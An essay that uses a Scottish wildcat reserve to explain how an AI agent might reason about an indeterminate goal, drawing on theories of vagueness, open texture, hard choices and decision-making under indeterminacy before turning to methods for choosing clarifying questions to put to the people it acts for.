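# When an AI's Goal Is Indeterminate: Asking People to Settle What It Means

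## When does a goal have no settled meaning?

People usually give an AI system its goal in ordinary words, chosen with only some cases in mind. Later the system may reach a case where the goal has several acceptable readings, and where nothing its principal has said, thought or done makes one of them the right one. (A principal is a person or body that an agent acts for and whose answers it treats as authoritative.) The goal is then indeterminate, and the system can respond with a clarification query, a question to the principal about what the goal requires. What an answer can achieve depends on the kind of indeterminacy, and philosophers of language and of value have described several kinds.

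Suppose the trustees of a nature reserve in the Scottish Highlands put an AI in charge and tell it to protect the wildcats. Genetic tests then show that the cats on the reserve are hybrids, descended from both wildcats and domestic cats. The trustees had never considered hybrids. Their instruction now has at least two precisifications, or admissible ways of making an indeterminate goal exact. On the first (P1), a wildcat is a cat with only wildcat ancestors, so the reserve has none. On the second (P2), a wildcat is a cat that lives as wildcats do, hunting and breeding in the wild without human help, so the reserve has plenty. The invented payoffs below show how well each of the AI's four options would protect the wildcats on each reading.

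| Option | P1: wildcat by ancestry | P2: wildcat by way of life |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the hybrids with captive-bred cats | 10 | 0 |
| Protect the hybrids | 0 | 8 |
| Restore habitat | 6 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 1 | 1 |

Doing nothing scores lower than restoring habitat on both P1 (1 against 6) and P2 (1 against 5), so the AI can rule it out without knowing what "wildcat" means or deciding whether a point on P1 is worth a point on P2. It can't rule out any of the other three options this way. Replacing the hybrids is best on P1 and worthless on P2, and protecting them is the reverse. Restoring habitat is best on neither, but each option that beats it on one reading loses to it on the other. Some rules for acting without an answer allow the AI to choose restoring habitat, and others don't.

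This problem exists in Scotland. Senn, Ghazali and colleagues (2018), in *Distinguishing the victim from the threat*, tested 295 wild-living and captive cats for genetic markers that separate wildcats from domestic cats. Of 60 museum specimens, mostly cats that gamekeepers shot as wildcats from 1895 onwards, 54 passed as wildcats. Of 125 cats found dead since about 1990, mostly on roads, 21 passed. None of the 19 cats trapped in a survey of promising wildcat areas passed. Conservationists have since acted on something like P1. According to Saving Wildcats' *Our approach to understanding hybridisation* (2025), the partnership has released 46 captive-bred cats into the Cairngorms and, after one released female bred with a hybrid, had some of her kittens neutered. P2 also has support. *Redefining introgressed protected mammals* (2003), a paper on Scottish wildcats and Australian dingoes, argues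 for protecting such animals for where and how they live, and for their cultural or ecological value, rather than for their appearance. The score of zero for protecting hybrids under P1 is probably too low. The *Genetic Scorecard Indicator* from NatureScot, Scotland's nature agency, notes that hybridisation may have preserved, in fragments, a wildcat genome that would otherwise have died out.

### Uncertainty and indeterminacy

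From here on, uncertainty means that there is a fact about what the goal requires, but the agent does not know it. Indeterminacy means that no existing fact settles what the goal requires in the case at hand.

An AI reading a laboratory report on a single cat can face both uncertainty and unsettled meaning. The report estimates the proportion of the cat's ancestry that is wildcat, called Q, and gives a range in which the true figure probably lies. Under NatureScot's *Definition of a Wildcat* (2023), a cat known only from a genetic sample counts as a wildcat if the bottom of that range is at least 0.75. The range reflects uncertainty about the cat's true ancestry, which a larger test can estimate more closely. When Senn and colleagues checked 76 cats with 3,097 markers instead of the usual 35, three that the smaller test had classed as hybrids came out at 0.764, 0.766 and 0.767. But no number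 of markers will show that the threshold should be 0.75 rather than 0.7 or 0.8. The agency and its partners agreed on that figure during an earlier conservation project.

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, shows how indeterminacy affects a decision, using a machine from the philosopher van Inwagen. A man called Alpha walks into a Cabinet and a man called Omega walks out. Alpha cares only about himself. A broker offers to make Omega rich if Alpha gives up some money now, which would mean missing a last party. In one version, the Cabinet has a 50 per cent chance of destroying Alpha and assembling somebody else. Williams sets the utility of investing at +100 if Alpha is Omega and −100 if he is not, and the utility of refusing at +10 and −90. Investing has an expected utility of 0 and refusing has one of −40, so Alpha should invest. In the other version, the Cabinet scrambles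 Alpha just enough to make it indeterminate whether he survives. The four utilities stay the same, but even if Alpha knows exactly where every particle will end up, he can't combine them as before, because there is no chance process whose odds he could use.

The reserve example works the same way. If the trustees had one of the two readings in mind all along, and the AI thought each equally likely, it could calculate expected payoffs. Assuming now that points in the two columns are worth the same, these would be 5 for replacing the hybrids, 4 for protecting them, 5.5 for restoring habitat and 1 for doing nothing, so the AI would restore the habitat. But if the trustees had neither reading in mind, it is unclear what the AI would be assigning a probability of one half to.

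Whether a goal has a settled meaning depends partly on what the trustees had in mind, which an AI often won't know. They may have founded the reserve to keep a bloodline going and never written that down, in which case asking them would reveal what they already meant. But if they just liked the idea of wildcats, there may be no such fact to find. An agent can therefore be uncertain whether its goal is indeterminate, and probably usually is.

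### Truth on every precisification

An agent can use supervaluation to reason about an indeterminate goal without first making it exact. Williams's version starts with all the ways of marking sentences true or false. The agent discards those that the facts and the meanings of the words rule out. The ones that remain are the precisifications, which Williams calls sharpenings. A sentence is determinately true if it is true on all of them, determinately false if it is false on all of them, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others.

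A pet cat in Edinburgh with no wild ancestors is not a wildcat on either P1 or P2, so it is determinately not a wildcat. Whether the hybrids are wildcats is indeterminate. Still, "either the hybrids are wildcats or they are not" is determinately true because it holds on both P1 and P2, even though neither half is determinately true. "Restoring habitat protects the wildcats better than doing nothing" is also determinately true, which is why the AI could rule out doing nothing.

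Not every reading of a vague word is admissible. Williams rules out any reading on which a borderline patch is red but a redder patch is not. By the same reasoning, no admissible reading of "wildcat" can include a cat with 70 per cent wildcat ancestry and exclude an otherwise identical cat with 80 per cent.

The method also allows for degrees. If S is the set of precisifications, a sentence p is true to degree

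k = (number of members of S on which p is true) / (number of members of S).

With only P1 and P2 in S, "the hybrids are wildcats" is true to degree 1/2. This degree has the mathematical structure of a probability, but the AI would be wrong to treat it as its confidence in a hidden fact. If we split P1 into a strict version (90 per cent ancestry) and a lenient one (75 per cent), and the hybrids fail both, the degree falls to 1/3, though nothing about the cats or the trustees has changed. For infinite sets, Williams replaces counting with a measure, a weighting over the precisifications that someone still has to supply.

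### Where the gaps come from

Vagueness is the most familiar reason a goal has no settled meaning. *Vagueness* (Égré, 2026) explains that vague words are marked by borderline cases, such as a man of 180 cm, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Vague words also give rise to the sorites, or heap, paradox. Its premises are that ten thousand grains make a heap and that removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Applying the second premise repeatedly leads to the plainly false conclusion that a single grain makes a heap. The same argument works for wildcat ancestry, lowered one per cent at a time.

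Where people draw the line greatly affects how many cats count as wildcats. Conservationists score a cat's coat on seven features, with up to three points for each. Senn and colleagues describe a Scottish survey of 45 cats in which six counted as wildcats at a threshold of 19 points and 22 at a threshold of 14.

Égré points out that vagueness can also concern which features count and how to weigh them against each other, as with "intelligent". "Wildcat" is another example, because a cat's genes and coat can conflict. Of 75 cats that passed the genetic test in the study by Senn and colleagues, 17 failed the coat test, and five cats passed the coat test but failed the genetic one. NatureScot uses different tests for different situations. It tells land managers, who may lawfully kill feral cats but not wildcats, to assume a cat is a wildcat if in doubt. The agency defines doubt there as a lack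 of information or experience, so this default is a rule for uncertainty. For the captive breeding programme, a committee of specialists considers some of the cats whose coat and genes conflict.

A concept has open texture if it can leave unforeseen cases undecided. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in 1945, and his first example was a cat. He imagined seeing and stroking a cat, then watching it grow to a gigantic size or come back from the dead, and asked whether it would be a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define the idea more generally. A predicate has open texture if there could be an object for which nothing in the word's established use or the non-linguistic facts determines whether the predicate applies.

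Waismann insisted that open texture differs from vagueness. People can fix a vague word with a more accurate rule, such as Shapiro and Roberts's rule that "tall" means at least 1.835 metres. They can't do that for open texture, because nobody knows where the next gap will be. If the trustees had written "at least 75 per cent wildcat ancestry" into their instruction, they would have dealt with the hybrids, but the AI would still have had no guidance on, for example, a cat cloned in a laboratory from a museum skin and raised indoors.

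*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann fails to separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. The objection seems fair, since he begins by asking whether he can be certain that there is a cat next door. It does not apply to Shapiro and Roberts's definition, which does not mention certainty.

The distinction has a rough counterpart in machine classifiers. An image classifier gives each possible label a probability. Égré treats a near tie between labels as a form of vagueness. When even the best label has a very low probability, Égré treats this as the problem of open texture, where the new item seems to belong to no existing category. But a blurred photograph can also produce low scores, so an AI could not tell from the scores alone whether it lacked a fact or whether there was no fact to find.

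A third source is a discovery that splits an old concept. Shapiro and Roberts borrow the example of "mother". Speakers could long assume that the same woman produced the ovum, carried the foetus and reared the child, adoption and step-parents aside. Technology separated these roles, and the old meaning of the word does not determine which one it refers to. Something similar happened to "wildcat". NatureScot dates the onset of hybridisation in Scotland to after the 1950s. Before then, cats with wildcat ancestors and cats that lived as wildcats do were more nearly the same animals, so nobody giving an instruction about wildcats had to say which they meant.

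Some philosophers would deny that the trustees' instruction has a gap here. On a view from Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, words for natural kinds refer to whatever shares the underlying nature of the familiar samples, and science finds out what that is. P1 would then have been correct all along. The history of jade counts against this view as a general rule. Chinese speakers had long used their word for one mineral, nephrite, when they met jadeite, a similar-looking stone with a different microstructure. After a period of debate, they extended the word to both. A reviewer of LaPorte's book *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* in Metapsychology concludes that either choice was permissible. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews likewise treats whether birds are a kind of dinosaur as a matter for decision. Shapiro and Roberts add that how people classify things depends on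 their purpose. Tomatoes go with lettuce in a recipe and with oranges in biology. Whether ancestry matters on the reserve would similarly depend on what the trustees want wildcats for, and they may not have worked that out.

### The small-improvement test

Even if the trustees settle what every word means, they may be unable to rank the options because their preferences are incomplete. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) describes the typical case, in which one option is better in some relevant respects, the other is better in others, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. This is easy to mistake for a tie, but a test can distinguish the two.

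Chang's example is dessert. You taste an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and find neither tastier. Adding whipped cream makes the pie tastier than it was, but when you taste again, you still don't find it tastier than the sorbet. The original pie and the sorbet were therefore not equally tasty, because if they had been, the improved pie would have been tastier than the sorbet. More generally, suppose A+ is a slightly improved version of A. If A is neither better nor worse than B, and A+ is better than A but not better than B, then A and B are not equally good. Every comparison has to be in the same respect (here, tastiness to you now), or "better" changes meaning partway through the argument.

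The AI could run this test on the trustees. Suppose they say that replacing the hybrids is neither better nor worse for the reserve than protecting them. The AI then offers to add a vet to the replacement plan, which they agree is an improvement, and asks again. If they now prefer replacement, the original options may have been equally good, or nearly so. If they still prefer neither, they face a hard choice, meaning that neither option is better and the two are not equally good. An AI that stores preferences as one number per option cannot represent that result, because if two numbers are not equal, one must be larger.

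One objection is that people who answer this way simply don't know which option is better. Chang has two answers. First, a person's own judgment settles the truth on some matters, such as how a dessert tastes to them. Second, on other matters, practical certainty is enough for deciding what to do, and people can be practically certain that neither option is better and that the two are not equal. The first answer helps little with the reserve, because the trustees have no special authority on how captive-bred cats fare in the wild. If they can't rank the plans before seeing the evidence, they may simply not know which is better.

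Philosophers disagree about whether hard choices are a kind of indeterminacy. Chang argues that they are not, because if it were indeterminate what you should do, it would always be rational to settle the matter arbitrarily, and then the choice would not be hard. In Chang's view, the options are "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal, and commitment is central to how agents respond to it. John Broome and others hold that indeterminacy does explain such cases. On both accounts, an AI that asks for more information about the options might still not be able to identify a best one.

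### The view that there is always a hidden fact

The main rival view is epistemicism, whose best-known defender is Timothy Williamson. Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries but people don't know where they are. For example, there is an exact minimum number of grains that makes a heap. On this view, the hybrids in the reserve either are wildcats or are not, regardless of what the trustees had in mind. P1 and P2 are then two hypotheses about an unknown fact, so the AI faces ordinary uncertainty and can use probabilities.

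This would simplify matters greatly. It also preserves classical logic, but supervaluation keeps every classical tautology too, so this advantage is smaller than it sounds. Égré reports that the view is disputed because it implies that there is a correct answer, known or not, to whether any given person is tall. The difficulty is worse with "wildcat" as the trustees used it. If they never thought about hybrids, and other speakers disagree about them, it is hard to see what could have fixed the word's boundary.

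Even if epistemicism is true, it gives the AI little reason to ask the trustees what the goal means. They know no better than the AI where the hidden boundary lies, so their answer is weak evidence about it. An epistemicist who still wants the AI to ask them needs a different reason, perhaps that they have the authority to run the reserve.

In Égré's own view, vagueness in words is best described as a mixture. A judgment that Safia is tall involves both uncertainty about Safia's height and an open threshold for "tall". The laboratory report on the cat had the same two parts.

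### Three theories, three kinds of feedback

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that these disputes already shape how people build AI systems, mostly without the builders noticing. They match three theories of vagueness to three kinds of feedback that designers might seek.

Epistemicism suits preference learning. If there is always a fact about what people want, a system can infer it from their behaviour. Stuart Russell, for instance, proposes machines that start out uncertain about human preferences and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. Dobbe and colleagues object that watching behaviour can amount to surveillance or lead to manipulation, and that behaviour is sometimes too sparse to learn from. The trustees, for example, may never have done anything that bears on hybrids.

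According to the second theory, ontic incomparabilism, the indeterminacy is in the world, so even complete knowledge of the universe would not show where heaps begin. Dobbe and colleagues connect this theory with the belief that there are many human values that cannot be reduced to one, and with refusal, which means rejecting a system's specification as unsuitable. On the reserve, refusal might mean telling the AI that "protect the wildcats" is no longer a suitable instruction and taking the decision away from it. Dobbe and colleagues consider it an open question whether refusal alone can lead to anything better.

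Semantic indeterminism attributes the lack of settled meaning to language. A concept is only as definite as its community's agreement on how to use it, so Greeks and Persians could draw the line for "heap" in different places without disagreeing about the world. The matching form of feedback is equitable outcomes, which Dobbe and colleagues define as measuring and correcting bias across social groups. They object that this leaves whoever applies the tools to decide what "fair" means.

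The matching works better as a description of research communities than as a consequence of the theories. Semantic indeterminism doesn't require anyone to measure outcomes across groups, and someone who thinks "wildcat" is semantically indeterminate could still ask the trustees. Before the matching, Dobbe and colleagues draw a more useful distinction. They define normative uncertainty as unknown features of the environment that an agent must learn in order to behave optimally, and normative indeterminacy as a lack of prior standards or consensus, which leaves the specification itself incomplete. Learning can reduce normative uncertainty, but for normative indeterminacy they want the people affected to deliberate, with room for dissent.

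That makes deciding who the principal is part of the problem. Chang wrote about one person choosing, and Dobbe and colleagues extend the idea of a hard choice to groups whose members differ in interests and power. The neighbours of a reserve in the Highlands include gamekeepers, who are allowed to shoot feral cats but not wildcats, and pet owners whose unneutered tomcats father hybrids. They all have a stake in what "wildcat" comes to mean there, but the AI's instructions mention only the trustees.

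## What can an agent do without asking?

The AI on the reserve could ask the trustees what should happen to hybrids, or it could act on the instruction as it stands. To act, it needs a rule. It could take any option that is best on at least one precisification, pick the option with the highest weighted average score across precisifications, or pick the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret on a precisification is the gap between its score and the best score available on that precisification. Replacing the hybrids, for instance, has a regret of 0 on P1 and 8 on P2. The AI could also choose at random or postpone the decision.

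| Option | Best on some reading? | Average at equal weights | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the hybrids | Yes (P1) | 5 | 8 |
| Protect the hybrids | Yes (P2) | 4 | 10 |
| Restore habitat | No | 5.5 | 4 |
| Do nothing | No | 1 | 9 |

The columns split over restoring habitat, which the first rule forbids and the other two select.

### Taking a side

The philosopher Brian Weatherson calls the first rule Caprice. It only requires a ranking within each reading, so the AI never has to decide whether a point on P1 is worth a point on P2. But it rules out compromises. Williams accepts this, and describes a patient on the borderline between life and death. Expensive treatment is best if the patient is alive, and no treatment if the patient is dead. A doctor who didn't know which was true might sensibly hedge with a cheap, mediocre treatment. But if no fact settles whether the patient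 is alive, Williams's theory forbids the cheap treatment, and the doctor must pick one of the other two. Caprice forbids restoring habitat for the same reason.

Caprice also allows some choices that nobody should make. Suppose the AI could protect the hybrids and also freeze tissue from captive wildcats, which adds one point on P1 and nothing on P2. Caprice allows protecting the hybrids without the tissue bank because that ties for best on P2, even though adding the tissue bank is better on one reading and no worse on the other. Bales (2017), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, uses a case with this structure against Williams and offers two repairs without choosing between them. The first keeps Caprice but rules out options that are dominated in this way, so it still forbids restoring habitat. The second chooses the option with the highest total score across the readings,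 which is restoring habitat, with 11.

A looser repair would allow anything undominated. Bales rejects it with the case of Bertha, who is about to enter van Inwagen's Cabinet and cares only about herself. She can take $100 now, have $1,000 paid to whoever comes out, or have $50.01 paid both to her now and to whoever comes out. Compared with taking $100 now, splitting the money gains her two cents if she survives and costs her $49.99 if she doesn't. Splitting is undominated, but it is a silly hedge. Explaining why requires comparing the sizes of gains and losses across readings, which Caprice avoids.

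### What would the weights measure?

If the AI gives P1 a weight of w and P2 a weight of 1 − w, the averages are:

- Replace the hybrids: 10w
- Protect the hybrids: 8(1 − w)
- Restore habitat: 6w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + w

Restoring habitat wins if w is between 1/3 and 5/9. Weighting the readings equally gives w = 1/2, which is inside that range, but this result depends on how the AI counts readings. If it splits P1 into the strict and lenient versions from the last section, keeps the same scores for both and counts each reading equally, ancestry gets a weight of 2/3. Replacing the hybrids then averages about 6.7 and restoring habitat about 5.7, so the AI would start removing cats because it had described one reading as two.

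With ordinary uncertainty, there is a fact about which hypothesis is true, and the weights measure how probable each one is. Splitting a hypothesis in two doesn't make it more probable. When the goal is indeterminate, there is no such fact, so the weights need some other meaning. Bales mentions similarity as a possibility. If the person leaving the Cabinet is very like the one who entered, the reading on which they are the same person might deserve more weight. On the reserve, the AI could similarly weight each reading by how well it fits the way the trustees have used "wildcat". The AI could study that fit, but it isn't obvious why fitting past usage better should make a reading count for more when the two readings conflict over what to do with the cats.

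The weights could instead be the probabilities that the trustees would adopt each reading if someone asked them. These are ordinary probabilities about a possible future event, so averaging makes sense again. But an AI that reasons this way relies on a predicted answer when it could get the real one by asking.

The weights also affect what Caprice allows. Theorists who represent a person's beliefs by a set of probabilities, such as Isaac Levi, often include every weighted mixture of the set's members. If we add mixtures of P1 and P2, restoring habitat is best on some of them, so Caprice no longer forbids it. Williams leaves the mixtures out, calling it "utterly ad hoc" to include them where the uncertainty comes from indeterminacy. That seems right about meaning, since no admissible reading of "wildcat" is 40 per cent P1. But the ban on compromise then depends on what goes into the set, and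 someone who thinks compromise is obviously reasonable could take this as a reason to include the mixtures.

Minimising the largest regret needs no weights, though it still compares points across readings. Its weakness is that an option the AI rejects can change what it chooses. Suppose the AI could also remove hybrids from the surrounding glens before releasing captive-bred cats, scoring 15 on P1 and −5 on P2. This option's largest regret is 13, so the AI won't take it. But it raises the best score on P1 from 10 to 15, which raises the largest regret of restoring habitat from 4 to 9. The largest regret of replacing the hybrids is still 8, so the AI now chooses that instead. Under equal-weight averaging, it would still choose to restore habitat.

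Regret does have a natural meaning on the reserve, as the size of the complaint the trustees could make if they later settled on a reading. With the original four options, they could complain of losing at most 4 points if the AI had restored the habitat, and 8 or 10 if it had taken a side and guessed wrong.

### Choosing at random and sticking to it

Williams builds a fuller theory on Caprice. Each precisification, combined with what the agent knows and cares about, gives a complete ranking of the options. An option is permissible if it ranks first on at least one precisification. The agent then picks a precisification at random, so its chance of choosing each option equals the share of precisifications that favour it. With only P1 and P2, the AI is equally likely to replace the hybrids or protect them. After it acts, it rules out every precisification on which the act was not permissible,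 and its later acts must be best on one that remains. Williams calls the list of remaining precisifications a scoreboard.

The scoreboard is meant to solve a puzzle about sequences of choices. In the example from the last section, Alpha gives up a party to make Omega rich, when it is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega. Now suppose the broker returns and offers Alpha half his money back if he cancels the deal. Accepting is best if Alpha is not Omega, so Caprice allows it. But investing and then cancelling leaves Alpha with +5 if he is Omega and −95 if he isn't, which is 5 points worse on either reading than the +10 or −90 he would have had by refusing at the start. If he chose at random each time, with independent even chances, he would invest and then cancel a quarter of the time. A scoreboard prevents this, because investing rules out the reading on which cancelling is best.

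Elga (2010) introduced the puzzle in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* to argue against imprecise probabilities in cases of ordinary uncertainty. He concluded that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities. If this applies to the reserve, the AI would have to return to a single weight on P1, and we would again have to explain what that weight measures. The argument is disputed. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, finds a rule that handles Elga's case, then constructs a more elaborate case that is harder to handle.

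An AI's earlier classifications can strongly constrain its later ones. Williams imagines 99 borderline colour patches running from red towards orange, with 100 possible places to draw the line. Suppose the AI classifies 99 borderline cats in the same way, ranked from the most wildcat ancestry to the least. If it sees the 91st cat first, it has a 9 per cent chance of calling it a wildcat. If it has already accepted the first 90, the chance is 90 per cent. The trustees might later find that the AI is applying a precise threshold that nobody chose for a reason.

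The randomness is harder to defend. If a hundred reserves faced this case and used this AI, about fifty would replace their hybrids and fifty would protect them. The average result would be 5 on P1 and 4 on P2. Restoring habitat on all hundred would give 6 and 5. Someone who favours neither reading could still prefer restoring habitat, since its average is higher on both, yet the theory rules it out on every reserve.

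Williams could reply that choosing at random differs from choosing to randomise. Picking one of two equally good cupcakes at random is a way of choosing a cupcake, but tossing a coin is a third option with its own payoffs. In the Cabinet case, the theory forbids a coin toss because on each reading some direct choice is better. A coin toss also leaves both readings open, so it gives no protection when the broker comes back. Williams regards this preference for deciding over tossing as a feature of the theory. Still, a developer who installs the rule in a hundred AIs looks much more like someone tossing coins than someone picking a cupcake. Williams also developed the theory for personal survival and is wary of assuming that it suits every kind of indeterminacy.

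### Putting the decision off

The theory can forbid an agent to postpone a choice even when postponing closes off no options, as Elga showed in a commentary on an early version of Williams's paper. Alpha can invest, refuse, or take a few dollars to face the same choice in five minutes, when he knows he will choose at random. If he is Omega, waiting is worth half of 100 plus half of 10, plus 1 for the dollars, which is 56, and investing now is worth 100. If he isn't Omega, waiting is worth −94 and refusing now is worth −90. Waiting isn't the best option on either reading, so the theory forbids it, even though whichever option Alpha ends up choosing, he would do better to wait first than to choose it immediately.

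Williams thinks Alpha should wait, and tries four ways of getting that result:

- **Planning ahead.** Alpha treats "wait, then invest" and "wait, then refuse" as options he can choose now. One of them is then best on each reading. This fails when the later offer depends on something remote, such as a vote at the United Nations, because nobody plans for every such contingency.
- **Following a complete plan one step at a time.** Each reading comes with a plan for every situation, and all the plans begin with waiting. Alpha only has to take a next step that fits a surviving plan. The cost is that this no longer resembles ordinary reasoning from present beliefs and options.
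- **Assuming the later choice.** On each reading, Alpha calculates as if he will later act on that reading. Williams finds this ad hoc on its own, and treats it as a shortcut to the complete plans.
- **Mind-making.** Alpha really makes up his mind when he acts, and comes to believe that he is Omega or that he isn't. On each reading he expects his later self to be rational, which means acting on that reading, so waiting costs him nothing.

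Williams is drawn to mind-making but doesn't want the theory to depend on it. The stepwise version seems safer for an AI with a principal. An AI that keeps a scoreboard only as bookkeeping can replace the hybrids and still report that the trustees never settled whether the hybrids were wildcats. If the AI has instead made up its mind, it believes the hybrids weren't wildcats, so it has no open question to report.

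Williams (2016) later argues in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* that agents should try to suspend judgement on indeterminate matters until circumstances force them to commit. On the reserve, waiting helps only if it might bring something useful, such as a decision by the trustees or a better option. If waiting amounts to doing nothing for a year, it gets the same poor scores for that year as doing nothing.

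### When the "ought" is indeterminate

All this concerns what it is rational to do. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams (2017) asks what guidance is available when it is indeterminate what an agent morally ought to do. In his opening example, a voter said something to Mary at a party that was a borderline case of promising to vote for her, but now prefers Fred's policies. Williams surveys three families of answer, which differ on the reserve.

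The first treats indeterminacy as ordinary uncertainty, as epistemicism does, but Williams thinks epistemicism fits moral words poorly. Timothy Williamson says we don't know where a word's boundary lies because slight changes in usage would move it. But if another community applied "permissible" quite differently, we would think they disagreed with us about what is permissible, not that their word meant something else. Williams prefers the view that the world itself is unsettled, as the future may be, and that people are uncertain about it in the usual way.

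Another family of approaches revises the logic of truth. Williams imagines a bower bird that values an outcome by the number of blue things in it. The bird can peck right to make one blue thing, or left to make two borderline blue things. If borderline claims are neither true nor false, the two things don't count and it should peck right. If such claims are both true and false, both things count and it should peck left. If truth comes in degrees and each borderline thing is blue to degree 0.6, pecking left adds 1.2, which is more than the 1 from pecking right. At degree 0.4, pecking left adds only 0.8, so the bird should peck right.

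Williams considers degrees the most promising of these, and proposes that an agent should take whichever option is permissible to the highest degree. For the reserve, the result depends on what the degrees apply to. If they scale the value of outcomes, as with the bower bird, the AI averages again and restores the habitat. If they scale permissibility, replacing the hybrids and protecting them each score 1/2, and restoring habitat scores 0 because it is best on neither reading. Williams notes that the analogous rule for ordinary uncertainty is known to give wrong answers, which is a reason to distrust applying degrees to permissibility.

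Under mind-making, the last family, an act is acceptable if it is not determinately wrong, because nobody can then criticise it while staying neutral. For example, anyone who condemns the AI for replacing the hybrids has to side with P2. Bales points out that this reasoning fails for dominated options, which a critic can fault without taking a side.

### Choosing for someone else

Alpha's money is his own, but Williams also considers choices that burden other people. In one case, Alpha will receive some goods, and either Omega or a third person, Beta, must do forced labour to pay for them. Omega's labour would be twice as hard as Beta's and last twice as long. If Alpha is Omega, Omega should do the labour, since the worker will at least have had the goods. If Alpha is not Omega, Beta should do it, because Beta's burden is lighter. So each choice is obligatory on one reading and wrong on the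 other.

Williams agrees that tossing a coin here seems callous, and explains why unease remains after the choice. Another agent could reach the opposite judgment in the same way, and each would have to think the other wrong, so both must admit that their way of deciding is unreliable. Either choice is still permissible in a weak sense, because it can't be criticized from a neutral standpoint.

That immunity doesn't extend to an AI that can easily reach its trustees. They can object that it should have asked, even if they favour neither P1 nor P2. The objection assumes that their answer would have some authority and be worth the trouble of getting, which are separate questions. But if the objection holds, an arbitrary choice is acceptable only when there is a good reason for not asking.

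The objection is stronger when a choice is irreversible. If the AI neuters the hybrids and the trustees then decide that they were wildcats, the AI can't undo what it did. The scoreboard doesn't help, because it only keeps the AI consistent with its own earlier choice. The averages and regrets don't account for the problem either, unless somebody lowers the score of options that leave the trustees less to decide.

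### When not asking is reasonable

The AI doesn't need to ask about hybrids when one option is best on every reading. Neutering the pet cats in a nearby village would help the wildcats whether ancestry or way of life defines them. The AI also doesn't need to ask when the answer makes almost no difference. It can file a photograph of a hybrid under either "wildcat" or "other", provided nobody will later use the folders to decide which cats to trap. It can also reasonably try something it can easily undo, such as closing a footpath for a week, if the trustees hear about it and can reverse it.

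When the trustees are out of reach and waiting would do more harm than a wrong guess, the AI should usually prefer an option that does tolerably well on each reading of the goal and leaves the trustees free to decide later. For example, if a moorland fire is approaching a den of hybrid kittens at night, the AI should have them moved, and the trustees can still decide afterward that the kittens aren't wildcats.

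## How does an agent choose what to ask and when to stop?

If asking is reasonable, the AI still has to pick a question. It could put dozens to the trustees, about hybrids, kittens, ancestry and fences, and they have other things to do. Researchers treat this as a problem in active learning, where a learner chooses the questions it learns from. When the thing to learn is a goal, most methods run through the same loop:

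1. List the candidate goals, usually with a probability for each.
2. For each possible question, predict the answers and work out how useful they would be.
3. Put the most useful question to the principal.
4. Raise the probability of the candidates that fit the answer and lower the others.
5. Stop and act when no remaining question is worth its price.

The main disagreement is over step 2, because "useful" can mean useful for learning the goal or useful for deciding what to do.

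### From medical interviews to assistance games

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applies an early version of the loop to advice about prenatal testing. Both tests raised the risk of miscarriage, so the right advice depended on how a woman felt about each of more than 70 possible outcomes. The standard way to measure this is to interview her about gambles. For example, the interviewer asks whether she would take a pill that cures her with probability p and otherwise kills her painlessly. The interviewer varies p until her answer changes, then starts again with the next outcome. Few patients would be willing to do this for all the outcomes.

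Chajewska and colleagues began instead with a probability distribution over patients' utilities, which a clinic could estimate from earlier patients. Their algorithm finds the best strategy under the current distribution and stops if the expected loss from recommending it is small enough. Otherwise it asks the most valuable question, updates the distribution and repeats. They proved that when a patient's utilities for different outcomes are independent, the best value of p to ask about is always one at which two strategies are equally good. The algorithm therefore asks about points where the best strategy changes, which may not be where the patient's utilities are most uncertain.

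Later work extended the loop to agents that act over many steps. Such an agent often tries to maximise a numerical score, given by a reward function. Active reward learning means choosing questions to find out what that function should be. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, note that an agent can learn how its environment behaves by watching it, but can rarely observe a reward.

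In an assistance game, a framework from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, a user and an agent share one reward, and only the user knows what it depends on. Asking a question is one of the agent's moves in the game rather than part of a separate interview. Each question reduces the reward, so the agent asks only when it expects to gain more than it loses. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adapts this framework to agents built on language models. Its agent looks only one exchange ahead, because solving such a game exactly is intractable.

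### Information that changes no decision

One way to score a question is by its expected information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty from hearing an answer, whether or not the answer changes the decision. Let b be the agent's current belief, which gives each candidate goal θ a probability b(θ). The uncertainty in b is its entropy:

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ)

If question q gets answer y with probability p(y), and b_y is the belief after hearing y, then

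EIG(q) = H(b) − Σ p(y) H(b_y).

Information is measured in bits. Learning which of two equally likely goals is right gives the agent 1 bit, and learning which of eight equally likely goals is right gives it 3.

Recent systems still choose questions this way. *CLAIM* (2026) describes a method that generates several clarifying questions, groups a language model's possible replies by meaning, and picks the question that most reduces the entropy across the groups. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to investment advice. Its system keeps 200 weighted guesses at what an investor cares about, each of which ranks the available portfolios. It favours questions that should reduce uncertainty about the ranking, and stops once that uncertainty has stayed low for several rounds. Uncertainty about the ranking is more relevant to the decision than uncertainty about the investor's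 whole outlook, but it still includes doubt about which portfolio comes ninth, which is unlikely to affect the choice.

The alternative is value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from hearing an answer before acting. If U(θ, a) is the payoff of action a when the goal is θ, the best the agent can expect on belief b is

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

and the value of a question is

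VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b).

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) subtract a penalty c from the value of each question. Their agent asks the question with the highest remaining value, and commits to an action when no question's remaining value is positive.

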